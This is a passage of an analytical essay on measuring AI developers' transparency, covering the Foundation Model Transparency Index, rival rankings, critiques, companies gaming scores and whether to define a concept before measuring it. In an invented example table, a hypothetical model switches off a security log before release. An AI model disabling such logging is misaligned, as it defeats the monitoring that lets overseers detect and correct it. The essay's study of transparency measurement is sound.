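|---|---|---|---|---|
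| IBM | 95 | 93% | 16 | 17 |
| Writer | 72 | 69% | 10 | 9 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 64% | 11 | 11 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 52% | 11 | 3 |
| Google | 41 | 40% | 6 | 4 |
| Amazon | 39 | 42% | 9 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 38% | 12 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 33% | 2 | 3 |
| Meta | 31 | 37% | 3 | 5 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 29% | 0 | 3 |
| Mistral | 18 | 20% | 4 | 0 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 16% | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 17% | 0 | 0 |

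OpenAI ranks second on safety and tenth on data. A hospital that wants to know how developers test for dangerous answers would therefore rank the companies differently from a novelist who wants to know what data they trained on.

The critics raised a related problem in 2023. The researchers sometimes split one topic into several yes-or-no questions, such as whether a developer tested for harm and whether outsiders could repeat the test. Splitting a topic distinguishes a good disclosure from a basic one, but it also gives the topic more weight in the score, and the critics objected that the researchers never discussed this.

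### Do other rankings agree?

xAI shares last place in the 2025 index with 14 points, but it is among the leaders in the AI Transparency Atlas, at about 80%. The two studies looked at different models. The index scored Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documentation of Grok 4.1, whose model card dates from November 2025, after the index's researchers had collected and marked their material.

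The newer model card explains xAI's high score in the Atlas better than the Atlas's heavy weighting of safety does. Mamirov and colleagues describe the card as concentrating on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses. The weighting can't explain the score by itself. xAI earned none of the 17 safety points in the index, so giving those indicators more weight would have left it even further behind.

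Differences in how the two lists award points probably contributed as well. A model can earn 11 points in the Atlas for details such as its developer's name, its version and release date, and the kinds of input and output it handles. The index awards a point for basic properties only if the developer also discloses the model's size and architecture. The Atlas's automated marking also hasn't been tested against human experts. xAI had probably become more open about safety by November, but the two scores can't show by how much. To find out, someone would have to score the same Grok 4.1 documents on both lists.

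A third ranking, *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency* by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared seven leading models on 21 measures. Meta's Llama 3.2 scored 88.9 out of 100, Google's Gemini 1.5 scored 62.5, OpenAI's o1-preview 44.7 and xAI's Grok-2 19.4. This agrees with the 2025 index about xAI but not about Meta, which scored below both Google and OpenAI in that index.

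A change in Meta's behaviour may explain much of this difference. In the 2024 index, which scored Llama 2, Meta was also ahead of Google and OpenAI. It fell behind with Llama 4, for which it published no technical report. The rankings seem to agree better when they cover models of a similar age. This is some evidence that they measure the same thing, but three rankings and a handful of companies are too few to establish it.

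Conclusions about groups of companies are less reliable. Americans for Responsible Innovation found that established firms were more transparent than startups, but warned that seven models were too few to determine why. Wan and colleagues also report a higher average for established firms in 2025, but without IBM, the established firms they list average about 30 and the startups about 40.

A different kind of index shows how much missing information can affect scores. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) scores how much influence people affected by AI have over it, and transparency makes up a quarter of the score. In the pilot results, OpenAI came first with 0.32 out of 1 and Anthropic second with 0.20. But the researchers had evidence on only about 40% of the indicators for OpenAI and 28% for Anthropic, and these scores leave out the indicators without evidence.

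Mushkani therefore recommends publishing a range, with every unknown counted as 0 at the lower end and as 1 at the upper end. If the gaps are spread evenly over the four parts of the index, OpenAI's range would run from about 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's from 0.06 to 0.78. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the pilot results can't show which company is ahead. Counting unknowns as 0 is easier to justify in an index of public disclosure, because a fact that nobody outside the company can find is not transparent. A range would still be useful there when the researchers might have missed a document.

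### Is it really transparency that the index measures?

Lambert and colleagues objected mainly that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. Researchers usually call a project transparent if it releases its model, data and test procedures so others can check and repeat the work. According to EleutherAI, a project could prioritize these releases and still score as low as 30. GPT-4 scored 48, including half of the points for methods and basic facts about the model, although OpenAI had disclosed nothing substantial about how it built GPT-4. The critics thought a research index should have given it 0.

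Many of the questions also assumed that the developer was a company with customers. BLOOM-Z lost points because its developers did not disclose how many people it affected or which industries used it. Anyone can download the model and run it privately, so the developers could have learned this only by monitoring users, if at all. The critics counted more than ten questions that made no sense for an open research model. They also thought BLOOM-Z should have received at least seven more points, because the researchers gave companies credit for restrictions in their terms of service but not BLOOM-Z for similar restrictions in its licence.

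The critics also argued that writing about possible harms isn't transparency, just as a gun company doesn't become more transparent by handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries. This is a fair objection to general warnings, which reveal nothing about the company. It is a weaker objection to test results, because if the gun company published how often its own guns misfired, customers would learn something that only the company had known.

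The index's researchers replied in correspondence that releasing a model's weights helped a developer earn points on six indicators. The critics found that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned points on five of the six. By their count, access to weights and data was worth only three points out of 100. The researchers also offered to award the points on user data to any developer that declared it did not store or sell such data. The critics replied that a research project shouldn't have to deny every accusation that someone might make.

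In 2024 the researchers replaced BLOOM-Z with StarCoder, an open model for writing computer code. Its developers wrote their own report and came first, with 85 points on the same 100 indicators. An open project could therefore score well on those indicators, at least with two companies behind it. This suggests that BLOOM-Z's low score was due in good part to how the researchers had gathered the information.

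Lambert then helped review the 2025 indicators. The new list has no question about government inquiries, which the critics had called unfair to developers that never received one. It also addresses another complaint by easing the rule on energy use for developers that rent their computers. But the weights and the data still account for only about three points, and the list still includes a question about tools for detecting a model's output. The critics had warned that this question could encourage developers to present unreliable detectors as if they worked.

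The researchers have largely accepted the description of the index behind the critics' main objection. Wan and colleagues present it as a measure of companies and leave out universities and non-profits. Because the index measures companies, its questions about customers and usage policies are fair, but a scientist who wants to rebuild a model should ignore the total and look at the few indicators on code, data and weights.

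### Gaming the score

Lambert and colleagues predicted that companies would game the index by hiring people to write documents. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. A company could learn from the first edition how to reach 82 points by copying other companies' disclosures. By 2024, it could reach 96 this way.

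Companies do tailor their answers to the index. Wan and colleagues report that almost all of IBM's answers in 2025 followed the format of the sample answers. Outsiders can still learn from such answers, for example when a company names its data suppliers to win a point. The index's researchers want to change what companies disclose, so some tailoring is a sign of success.

Gaming the score does harm when a company earns a point for an answer as uninformative as "text generation". It can also divert effort from subjects that earn no points. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI has published much more than Anthropic about how its models affect users' mental health, but no indicator covers this. A company that cared only about its score would drop that work and publish something that earns a point, such as an organisation chart.

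Developers get no points for explaining why they withhold information. For 27 indicators, Anthropic gave the same short statement that the information was proprietary. Google declined to disclose information on 30 but often gave specific reasons, for example that exact computing figures could help competitors work out its approach. Both companies scored zero on these indicators, even though readers can examine and dispute Google's reasons.

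Mamirov and colleagues expect some companies to focus on the sections of the Atlas worth the most points. They argue that gaming is difficult because their system rewards detail and because readers can compare companies over time. This would stop a company from raising its score by only adding a heading, but it might not stop one that writes three detailed pages about a weak test, because the language models rate how complete a document is and don't examine the test. Mushkani admits that companies could publish documents without changing their practices, and gives extra credit for outside audits, which are harder to fake.

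### Seeing and knowing

None of these scores shows that a company's statements are true. Wan and colleagues rely on official company sources and do not check them against internal records. METR did make that kind of check, and found that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its research.

An unverified statement can still be useful. According to research that Wan and colleagues cite, 16 companies had promised the White House that they would protect their model weights from theft, but by the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the index described their protections, some because the researchers had asked. Outsiders still don't know whether those protections would prevent theft, but they now have specific claims that an auditor could test and that could embarrass a company after a break-in.

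True statements can also mislead. Meta reported that training Llama 4 caused emissions equivalent to 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide, based on the electricity grids where the training took place, or zero after accounting for Meta's purchases of clean energy. Meta published and explained both figures, but a reader who saw only the zero could conclude that the training had used no fossil fuel. Documents also go out of date. Anthropic once released an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet without explaining what had changed, and Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that many developers started calling it Claude 3.6 to avoid confusion.

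In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), the communication scholar Mike Ananny and the AI researcher Kate Crawford argued that looking inside a system doesn't guarantee that people understand it, and that understanding it doesn't give them the power to change it. The paper on the first edition of the index cited them for a similar warning, that organisations often keep their bad practices unless the public or the government puts pressure on them. Lambert and colleagues complained that the index's researchers quoted such warnings and then ignored them. That seems too harsh now, because the researchers have worked with policymakers, and companies have published new information at their request. But a score still can't show whether anyone used that information.

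A disclosure that earns a point may be useful mainly to specialists, as IBM's answer about risk shows. The company published seven test results, including 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaking personal information, where a higher number is better. Most readers can't tell whether 0.81 is safe enough for a hospital, and the figures are for Granite 3.0, although the index lists IBM's model as Granite 3.3. But IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to release what outsiders need to repeat its risk tests, so a specialist could run them on the newer model and explain the results to the hospital.

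## Should a study define transparency before measuring it?

Rankings and laws need a definition of transparency before any data is collected, but researchers studying unfamiliar practices usually do better to observe first and work out the definition from what they find. A better search can settle some disputes over transparency scores, such as whether BLOOM-Z's developers had named the owner of their computing hardware, but whether an index should include that question depends on what transparency means.

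### The case for defining first

Political scientists have long had the same problem with democracy, which people also define in many ways. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) distinguishes four levels between a word and a score. The table applies them to the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | All the meanings people attach to the word | Everything from labelling a chatbot to publishing training data |
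| Systematised concept | The meaning that one group of researchers adopts | Roughly, what a company discloses about its flagship model and its own practices |
| Indicators | Rules for scoring cases | 100 yes-or-no questions |
| Scores | The results | 46 for Anthropic in 2025 |

Someone might object to a score of 5 out of 10 for democracy in Mexico before 2000, when the party that had dominated the country lost the presidency. Adcock and Collier point out that this person could mean either that the indicator fails to capture what the researchers meant by democracy, or that the researchers meant the wrong thing. Only the first is a complaint about measurement, and nobody can test it without a written definition. The critics of BLOOM-Z's score made both complaints at once, which is partly why the two sides didn't address each other's arguments.

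*Position* (2025), which applies these levels to tests of generative AI, adds that keeping the two debates apart lets more people join the one about the concept. A data worker may have no opinion on how to score a system card but can still say whether transparency should cover wages. AI researchers often skip the debate about the concept. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition.

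The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) makes the definition the first of ten steps, because "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". Researchers should then choose indicators that measure what they want to know, even if other data are easier to get. For example, an index of how well a country innovates should count new products, which are an output, but not research spending, which is an input. Researchers building a transparency index have a similar choice between counting a company's documents and testing what readers can learn from them. The handbook leaves the right definition to experts in the field.

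*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) shows what can happen when researchers confuse a concept with its indicator. American hospitals used software to find the patients who most needed extra care, and the software treated high past costs as a sign of great need. But Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than white patients who were equally ill. Only 18% of the patients one such program selected were Black. Even with accurate cost figures, the program would still have picked the wrong people.

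Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures its concept, into seven aspects. A transparency index could be tested on each.

| Aspect | What to ask about a transparency index |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible to people who know the companies? |
| Content validity | Do the indicators cover everything in the definition and nothing else? |
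| Convergent validity | Do companies score similarly on other sound measures of transparency? |
| Discriminant validity | Does the score partly measure something else, such as how many staff a company can spare to write documents? |
| Predictive validity | Can outsiders answer more questions about a high-scoring company, including questions that are not in the index? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores fit well-founded expectations, for example that companies disclose more after a law requires it? |
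| Consequential validity | When people use the scores, do companies publish more useful information? |

A study can't assess content validity without a definition of transparency, and the other tests are much weaker without one. For example, two indices might agree because both reward long documents. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, warn that indicators can agree because they share a bias.

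A study could use the definition of transparency that Greg Michener and Kate Bersch proposed in their research on governments. Michener (2013) explains in *OpenGov Conversations* that information has to be visible, meaning complete and easy to find, and that people have to be able to draw accurate conclusions from it, which he and Bersch call inferability. Third-party checks, charts, detailed breakdowns and machine-readable files all make it easier to draw conclusions from information, though much depends on the audience.

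This definition is stricter than a count of disclosures. For example, Google's vague statement about copyrighted training data is easy to find, but a novelist can conclude almost nothing from it. The definition also helps explain readers' unease about METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic. Michener describes election authorities in Panama and the Dominican Republic that check political parties' accounts but publish only a summary, so people wonder whether the parties manipulated the figures or influenced the authorities. METR's checks make Anthropic's statements more credible, but the redactions similarly leave the record incomplete.

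Inferability is harder to score than visibility. Scoring inferability would require giving readers the documents and testing what they conclude, which none of the AI indices does.

### The case for observing first

The sociologist Herbert Blumer thought that many social concepts couldn't have a fixed definition. His 1953 paper *What is Wrong with Social Theory?* distinguished definitive concepts from sensitising ones. A definitive concept, such as a triangle, has features that determine whether something is an example of it. A sensitising concept only suggests where to look. He later wrote in *Sociological Analysis and the "Variable"* that terms such as "social cohesion" and "authority" have no fixed indicators, so researchers construct new ones for each problem.

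Transparency looks like a concept of this kind. A chatbot user may want to know how long the company keeps conversations, but this question makes little sense for a model that people download and run privately. A researcher with a sensitising concept would look at how each developer informs outsiders and adjust the questions to fit.

It is unclear how such a study would ever produce a score. Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* criticises Blumer for implying that sensitising concepts lead to definitive concepts while insisting that society changes too much for anyone to reach definitive concepts.

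Interpretive flexibility, an idea from the sociology of technology, offers another argument for the observational approach. Different groups give the same technology different meanings until one meaning prevails. Smith and colleagues suspect that no single meaning of transparency may ever prevail in generative AI, because people use the technology for so many purposes, from medicine to art. If they are right, any definition will suit some groups better than others. Their own survey was still largely definitional, because they took its 13 features mainly from the research literature, and respondents could rate those features but not add others to the ratings.

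The history of temperature shows how a concept and its measure can improve together. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang explains that early thermometer makers couldn't find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter without knowing the temperature, which required a thermometer they already trusted.

They escaped the circle gradually. They began with the feeling of hot and cold, and built simple instruments that roughly matched it. The instruments were more consistent than the feeling, so people came to trust them when the two conflicted, for instance when lukewarm water felt hot to a cold hand. Later they added numbers, using the freezing and boiling of water as fixed points. In the 1840s the French scientist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type and found that mercury thermometers made with different glass gave different readings,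 while air thermometers were more consistent. Lord Kelvin then defined temperature without relying on any particular substance.

Adcock and Collier describe a similar circle in social science, where researchers need good concepts to build a theory and a good theory to choose their concepts. They too think researchers escape it by improving each in turn. The comparison with temperature is encouraging, but transparency has no equivalent of boiling water, a case that everyone can reproduce and agree on. Companies also read their transparency scores and respond to them, so publishing a measurement can change what is being measured.

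### One developer, two methods

Suppose that an invented developer, Larkfield, releases a model and publishes twelve facts about it. One researcher scores Larkfield on a list of ten items, written in advance:

1. The model's size
2. Its main sources of training data
3. The computing power used to train it
4. The energy used to train it
5. The pay of data workers
6. Results of capability tests
7. Results of tests for dangerous capabilities
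8. An outside audit
9. Forbidden uses
10. How long the company keeps users' data

A second researcher has no list, reads all twelve facts and then sorts them into groups.

| What Larkfield published | Fixed list | Group chosen after reading |
|---|---|---|
| The model has about 300 billion parameters | 1 point | The product |
| Its training data ends in March | Not on the list | The product |
| It scored 71% on a coding test | 1 point | The product |
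| Website owners can block Larkfield's crawler | Not on the list | Rules and choices |
| Customers may not use the model for surveillance | 1 point | Rules and choices |
| Larkfield deletes conversations after 30 days | 1 point | Rules and choices |
| In a test, the model gave little help with biological weapons | 1 point | The decision to release |
| Staff used the model internally for ten weeks before release | Not on the list | The decision to release |
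| Larkfield delayed the release after the model switched off a security log | Not on the list | The decision to release |
| Two members of the safety team opposed the release | Not on the list | The decision to release |
| The previous model's coding score was too high because of a marking error | Not on the list | Corrections |
| The outside audit that Larkfield promised last year did not take place | 0 points | Corrections |

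Larkfield scores 5 out of 10. The list shows that it disclosed nothing about its main data sources, computing power, energy or data workers' pay. The second researcher could easily miss all four, because the documents don't mention them.

But the list misses some of the most interesting facts. Few companies would admit that their own safety staff had opposed a release, yet Larkfield gets no credit on the list for doing so. The second researcher groups this admission with the delay and the internal use, and notices that Larkfield is unusually open about how it makes decisions.

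The audit item shows a flaw in the list. Larkfield gets 0, the same score as a company that never mentions audits, even though it disclosed that no audit took place. The item was supposed to reward disclosure, but it rewards good conduct. The first researcher could fix this by giving a point for any clear answer, but would first have to decide whether the index is meant to measure disclosure or conduct.

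The second researcher's groups are also open to dispute. Someone else might put the biological weapons test with the coding test, in a group for test results. Even the number of facts depends on judgement, since the delay and its cause could count as two.

Reading about more developers would help the second researcher. If one of thirty companies published what it pays data workers, the researcher would add pay as a category and notice that the other twenty-nine hadn't published it. But the researcher couldn't learn from observation alone what no company discloses, which in the 2025 index included the overlap between training data and test questions.

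### Comparison, challenge, gaming and cost

A fixed list makes companies easier to compare. If a rival publishes seven of the ten items and nothing else, it scores two points higher than Larkfield, and readers can see why. To compare the two companies, the second researcher would have to go back and apply the finished groups to both.

The same question can still mean different things for different companies. Adcock and Collier describe a five-country study of political participation that counted party membership. Membership meant something different in the United States, so the researchers counted campaign work there instead. The designers of a transparency index could likewise ask companies that run their own chatbots how many people use them, and ask developers of downloadable models how often people download them. They would have to justify treating the two answers as equivalent, but using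 different questions would be fairer than giving every open project a zero for something it can't know.

A fixed list is also easier to challenge. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) recommends writing out a concept in full partly because people can then examine and dispute it. Anthropic knew exactly what an indicator required, so it could argue that the indicator should be split into parts. Larkfield would find it harder to dispute the second researcher's groups without seeing the notes behind them.

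Companies can game a fixed list because they know what earns points. Branford and Kraft give an example from capability tests, where Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Companies can't target categories that don't exist yet, so a first observational study is harder to game. Once the categories are published, however, companies can target them in later studies. Companies also choose what to disclose, so one that published hundreds of trivial facts might look more open than it was.

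Fixed lists used to have the advantage of taking less work. Writing a good one took months, but scoring another company on it was fairly quick, whereas open coding required people to read everything closely. AI has reduced the work involved in both. Dell and Rambachan (2026) argue in *The Measurement Revolution?* that economists used to struggle to find any measure that worked at scale, and now struggle to choose among many plausible ones. A researcher could ask a model for fifty definitions of transparency, score every company on each, and publish the one with the most striking result. Dell and Rambachan want researchers to state what they are trying to measure and check their measures against explicit criteria.

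### Letting missing data set the weights

Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland combined the two approaches in an index of governments. They first defined transparency narrowly, as how far governments collect and publish aggregate data, and then used the data to decide how much each item should count. The World Bank publishes the same set of statistics for many countries, and a lot of the entries are blank. In their book *Information, Democracy, and Autocracy*, they explain that they used these blanks, which researchers normally treat as a nuisance, as evidence of how transparent each government was.

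Their statistical method, item response theory, also has a long history in exam marking. It treats each statistic as an exam question and each published figure as a correct answer. In its usual form, the model is:

chance that a country reports an item = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k))

k = discrimination × (transparency − difficulty)

An item is difficult if few countries report it. It has high discrimination if transparent countries report it much more often than secretive ones. If a country has a transparency of 1, and an item has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, then k is 1 and the chance that the country reports the item is 73%. If the item's difficulty is 3 instead, k is −2 and the chance is 12%. The model estimates difficulty, discrimination and each country's transparency from the pattern of blanks, so the researchers don't choose these numbers.

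The original index covers 125 countries from 1980 to 2010. It uses 240 statistics, according to QoG, a data catalogue at the University of Gothenburg. *Measuring Transparency, Again* (Hollyer, Ge and colleagues, 2024) updated the index with 228 statistics. *Measuring Debt Transparency in Developing Countries* (Bau, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a similar model to measure how openly 113 countries reported their debts between 1994 and 2022.

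If applied to AI developers, this method would give almost no weight to terms of use, because all 13 companies in the 2025 index published them. It would end some arguments over weighting, but 13 companies are far too few to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of 100 items, whereas the original government index had up to 3,875 combinations of country and year. The model also puts every company on a single scale, which doesn't suit a company like OpenAI that does much better on safety than on data.

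Rare disclosures aren't necessarily important either. Few companies publish an organisation chart, but that doesn't make the chart more valuable to the public than a safety test. Mukundan and colleagues argue that the choice and weighting of components define what any index represents, so a good statistical fit can't show that the definition is right.

The method also requires an existing list, because a blank is visible in the World Bank's tables only if the bank has a row for that statistic. A government that can't afford to collect a figure leaves the same blank as one that hides it. This isn't an error in Hollyer and colleagues' index, since their definition covers both collecting and publishing data. But for AI developers' safety tests, the difference between not running a test and not publishing its results matters.

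### Asking the people affected

In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) recruited health workers, other staff, patients, carers and medical students for six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals, each with 20 to 29 people.

Participants at the first workshop received no definition of transparency. They answered seven open questions on sticky notes, and three coders sorted the 275 comments into 74 categories and ten themes. Of the 29 people who answered a questionnaire, 13 had never come across the idea of AI transparency, but 25 considered it important or very important.

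The second workshop was much less open. The researchers took 26 possible indicators from a Swiss government standard, the EU AI Act and the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Participants sorted these into essential, useful and accessory, and 18 remained. The last workshop added two more, on data confidentiality and on patients' information and consent. Participants therefore had real influence over the choice of indicators, but mostly by choosing from lists that experts had written.

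The indicator they most often called essential, at 84%, was the ability to ask for a human review of an automated decision. Explanations of the main factors in a decision, documentation of training data and the model's confidence were each called essential by 68%. The top result is odd because human review is a service, not information, and Michener and Bersch's definition would exclude it. A hospital choosing software should probably listen to its patients and staff on this. An index of what developers disclose could reasonably leave human review out, or record only whether the developer says it is available.

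The results also depended on how the researchers asked. Regulatory, economic and environmental concerns together formed one of the most common themes in the open comments, but when participants had to sort the indicators, only 4% called the environmental ones essential. People may mention a concern without making it a condition for using a tool.

In later workshops, participants rated how much transparency they would need before accepting AI in five situations. The average rose from about 6.5 out of 10 for a public information tool to more than 7.7 for a tool that influences treatment. A 20-minute briefing on methods of explaining AI changed no situation's average by more than 0.25 points, too little to mean anything in such a small group. The participants were volunteers at a single hospital, so Bjelogrlic and colleagues recommend reusing their method but not their numbers.

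### Revising a definition

Researchers can also start with a definition and let the results correct it. Adcock and Collier describe how some countries in Central and South America held fairly free elections while the military kept control of some policy areas. These countries scored as democracies under the usual definition, which seemed wrong, so scholars added a requirement that the elected government have the power to rule. Adcock and Collier call this a "friendly amendment" because it helps the definition capture what its supporters already meant.

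The Foundation Model Transparency Index also made a friendly amendment when it stopped accepting "text generation" as a description of a model's capabilities. The 2025 edition as a whole changed much more, which made its scores harder to compare with those from earlier years. Researchers who expect to revise an index could keep a core set of questions unchanged and report the score on those questions separately.

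### Can anyone observe without a definition?

A critic could say that the observational approach is impossible. To record what developers reveal, a researcher has to decide who counts as a developer, which documents to read and what counts as a fact. If Larkfield had also announced a new office in Leeds, the second researcher would have left it out, and so must already have had some idea of transparency. The workshops in Geneva had the same limitation, because the researchers opened by asking for indicators of transparency.

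This is true, but the starting idea can be rough. A study could start with "anything a developer tells outsiders about how it builds, tests or runs its models", which would exclude the office in Leeds but could still include the two people who opposed the release. The makers of early thermometers also started with a rough idea, the feeling of heat, and later trusted their instruments over it. The observational approach differs in that researchers remain willing to change the idea.

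The criticism does apply to researchers who believe they have no starting idea. Timmermans and Tavory (2012), in *Theory Construction in Qualitative Research*, found that sociologists who tried to let theories emerge from their data had produced few new ones, partly because of that approach. They recommend abductive analysis, in which researchers bring existing theories to the data and look for observations that those theories can't explain. A researcher could therefore compare Larkfield's documents with the ten-item list and pay most attention to whatever doesn't fit it. Researchers should also write down their starting idea and what it led them to leave out, so that others can judge how much it shaped the result.

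### Whose values does a definition contain?

The main argument against defining first is that a definition reflects the values of the people who wrote it, and a score based on it makes those values look like facts. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a program American courts used to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Journalists called it unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker called it fair because a high rating meant the same chance of rearrest for both groups. A program like this can't meet both standards when the two groups' actual rearrest rates differ. The two sides were therefore disagreeing about what fairness is, but they argued in mathematical terms that few defendants could follow.

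Transparency indices involve similar choices, even when every question is worth one point. Adcock and Collier accept that researchers have to choose between meanings. They ask only that researchers justify their choice by the purpose of the study, rather than insist that it is what the word "really" means.

A definition of transparency based on what developers publish will also be biased, because it will reflect what they like to publish. If researchers had derived their categories from the 2025 disclosures, terms of use would probably have featured heavily and data workers' wages much less. A purely observational study could therefore give developers even more influence over what transparency means, and critics would find the bias harder to spot than in a published list.

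The argument is stronger when it concerns what happens to a definition later. Branford and Kraft describe how benchmarks become standards. One popular test of whether models produce hateful language became a standard part of safety assessments despite its known flaws, and it depends on an automated scoring service that will soon close. The first Foundation Model Transparency Index influenced the EU AI Act within months, so choices that a few researchers made in 2023 may affect companies for years. This is a good reason to involve more people in writing the list and to revise it, but not to do without one.

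### Which approach suits which purpose?

A ranking needs a definition, a list of indicators and weights that the researchers fix before they see any scores. Otherwise they could adjust the rules, even unintentionally, until the companies they expected to do well came out on top. They don't have to publish a single total. The OECD handbook describes a long-running dispute between people who want an overall figure because it attracts attention and people who would publish only the separate indicators because they consider any weighting arbitrary. Publishing both the total and the separate indicators seems sensible.

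Observation is better for practices that nobody understands well yet, such as how companies use unreleased models internally. A list of questions written now would probably contain the wrong ones. Dell and Rambachan recommend that researchers who have no credible criteria for judging a measure start with discovery, then test what they find on data they haven't used. In one study they cite, researchers used an algorithm to look for features in defendants' photographs that predicted which people judges would detain. Looking well-groomed appeared to matter, and this held up in photographs that the researchers had set aside. A transparency researcher could derive categories from half of the developers and check whether they fit the other half. There are few frontier developers, so it may be more practical to test the categories on the same companies' next system cards.

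A law has to define its requirements first, because a company can't comply with a standard that the regulator sets afterwards. It also needs more than a points system. Michener criticises a rating of freedom-of-information laws that subtracts only 2 points out of 150 if citizens have to justify their requests, although this one rule can make a law nearly useless. Michener would put such rules on a separate list of unacceptable practices. For AI developers, the list might include publishing false safety results, so that a company couldn't offset them by disclosing its energy use.

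Regulators still need observation to keep the law up to date. An agency that collected reports of only the incidents on its list might never learn of a case like the Medicare breach, so it should also accept open-ended reports and read them before the next revision.
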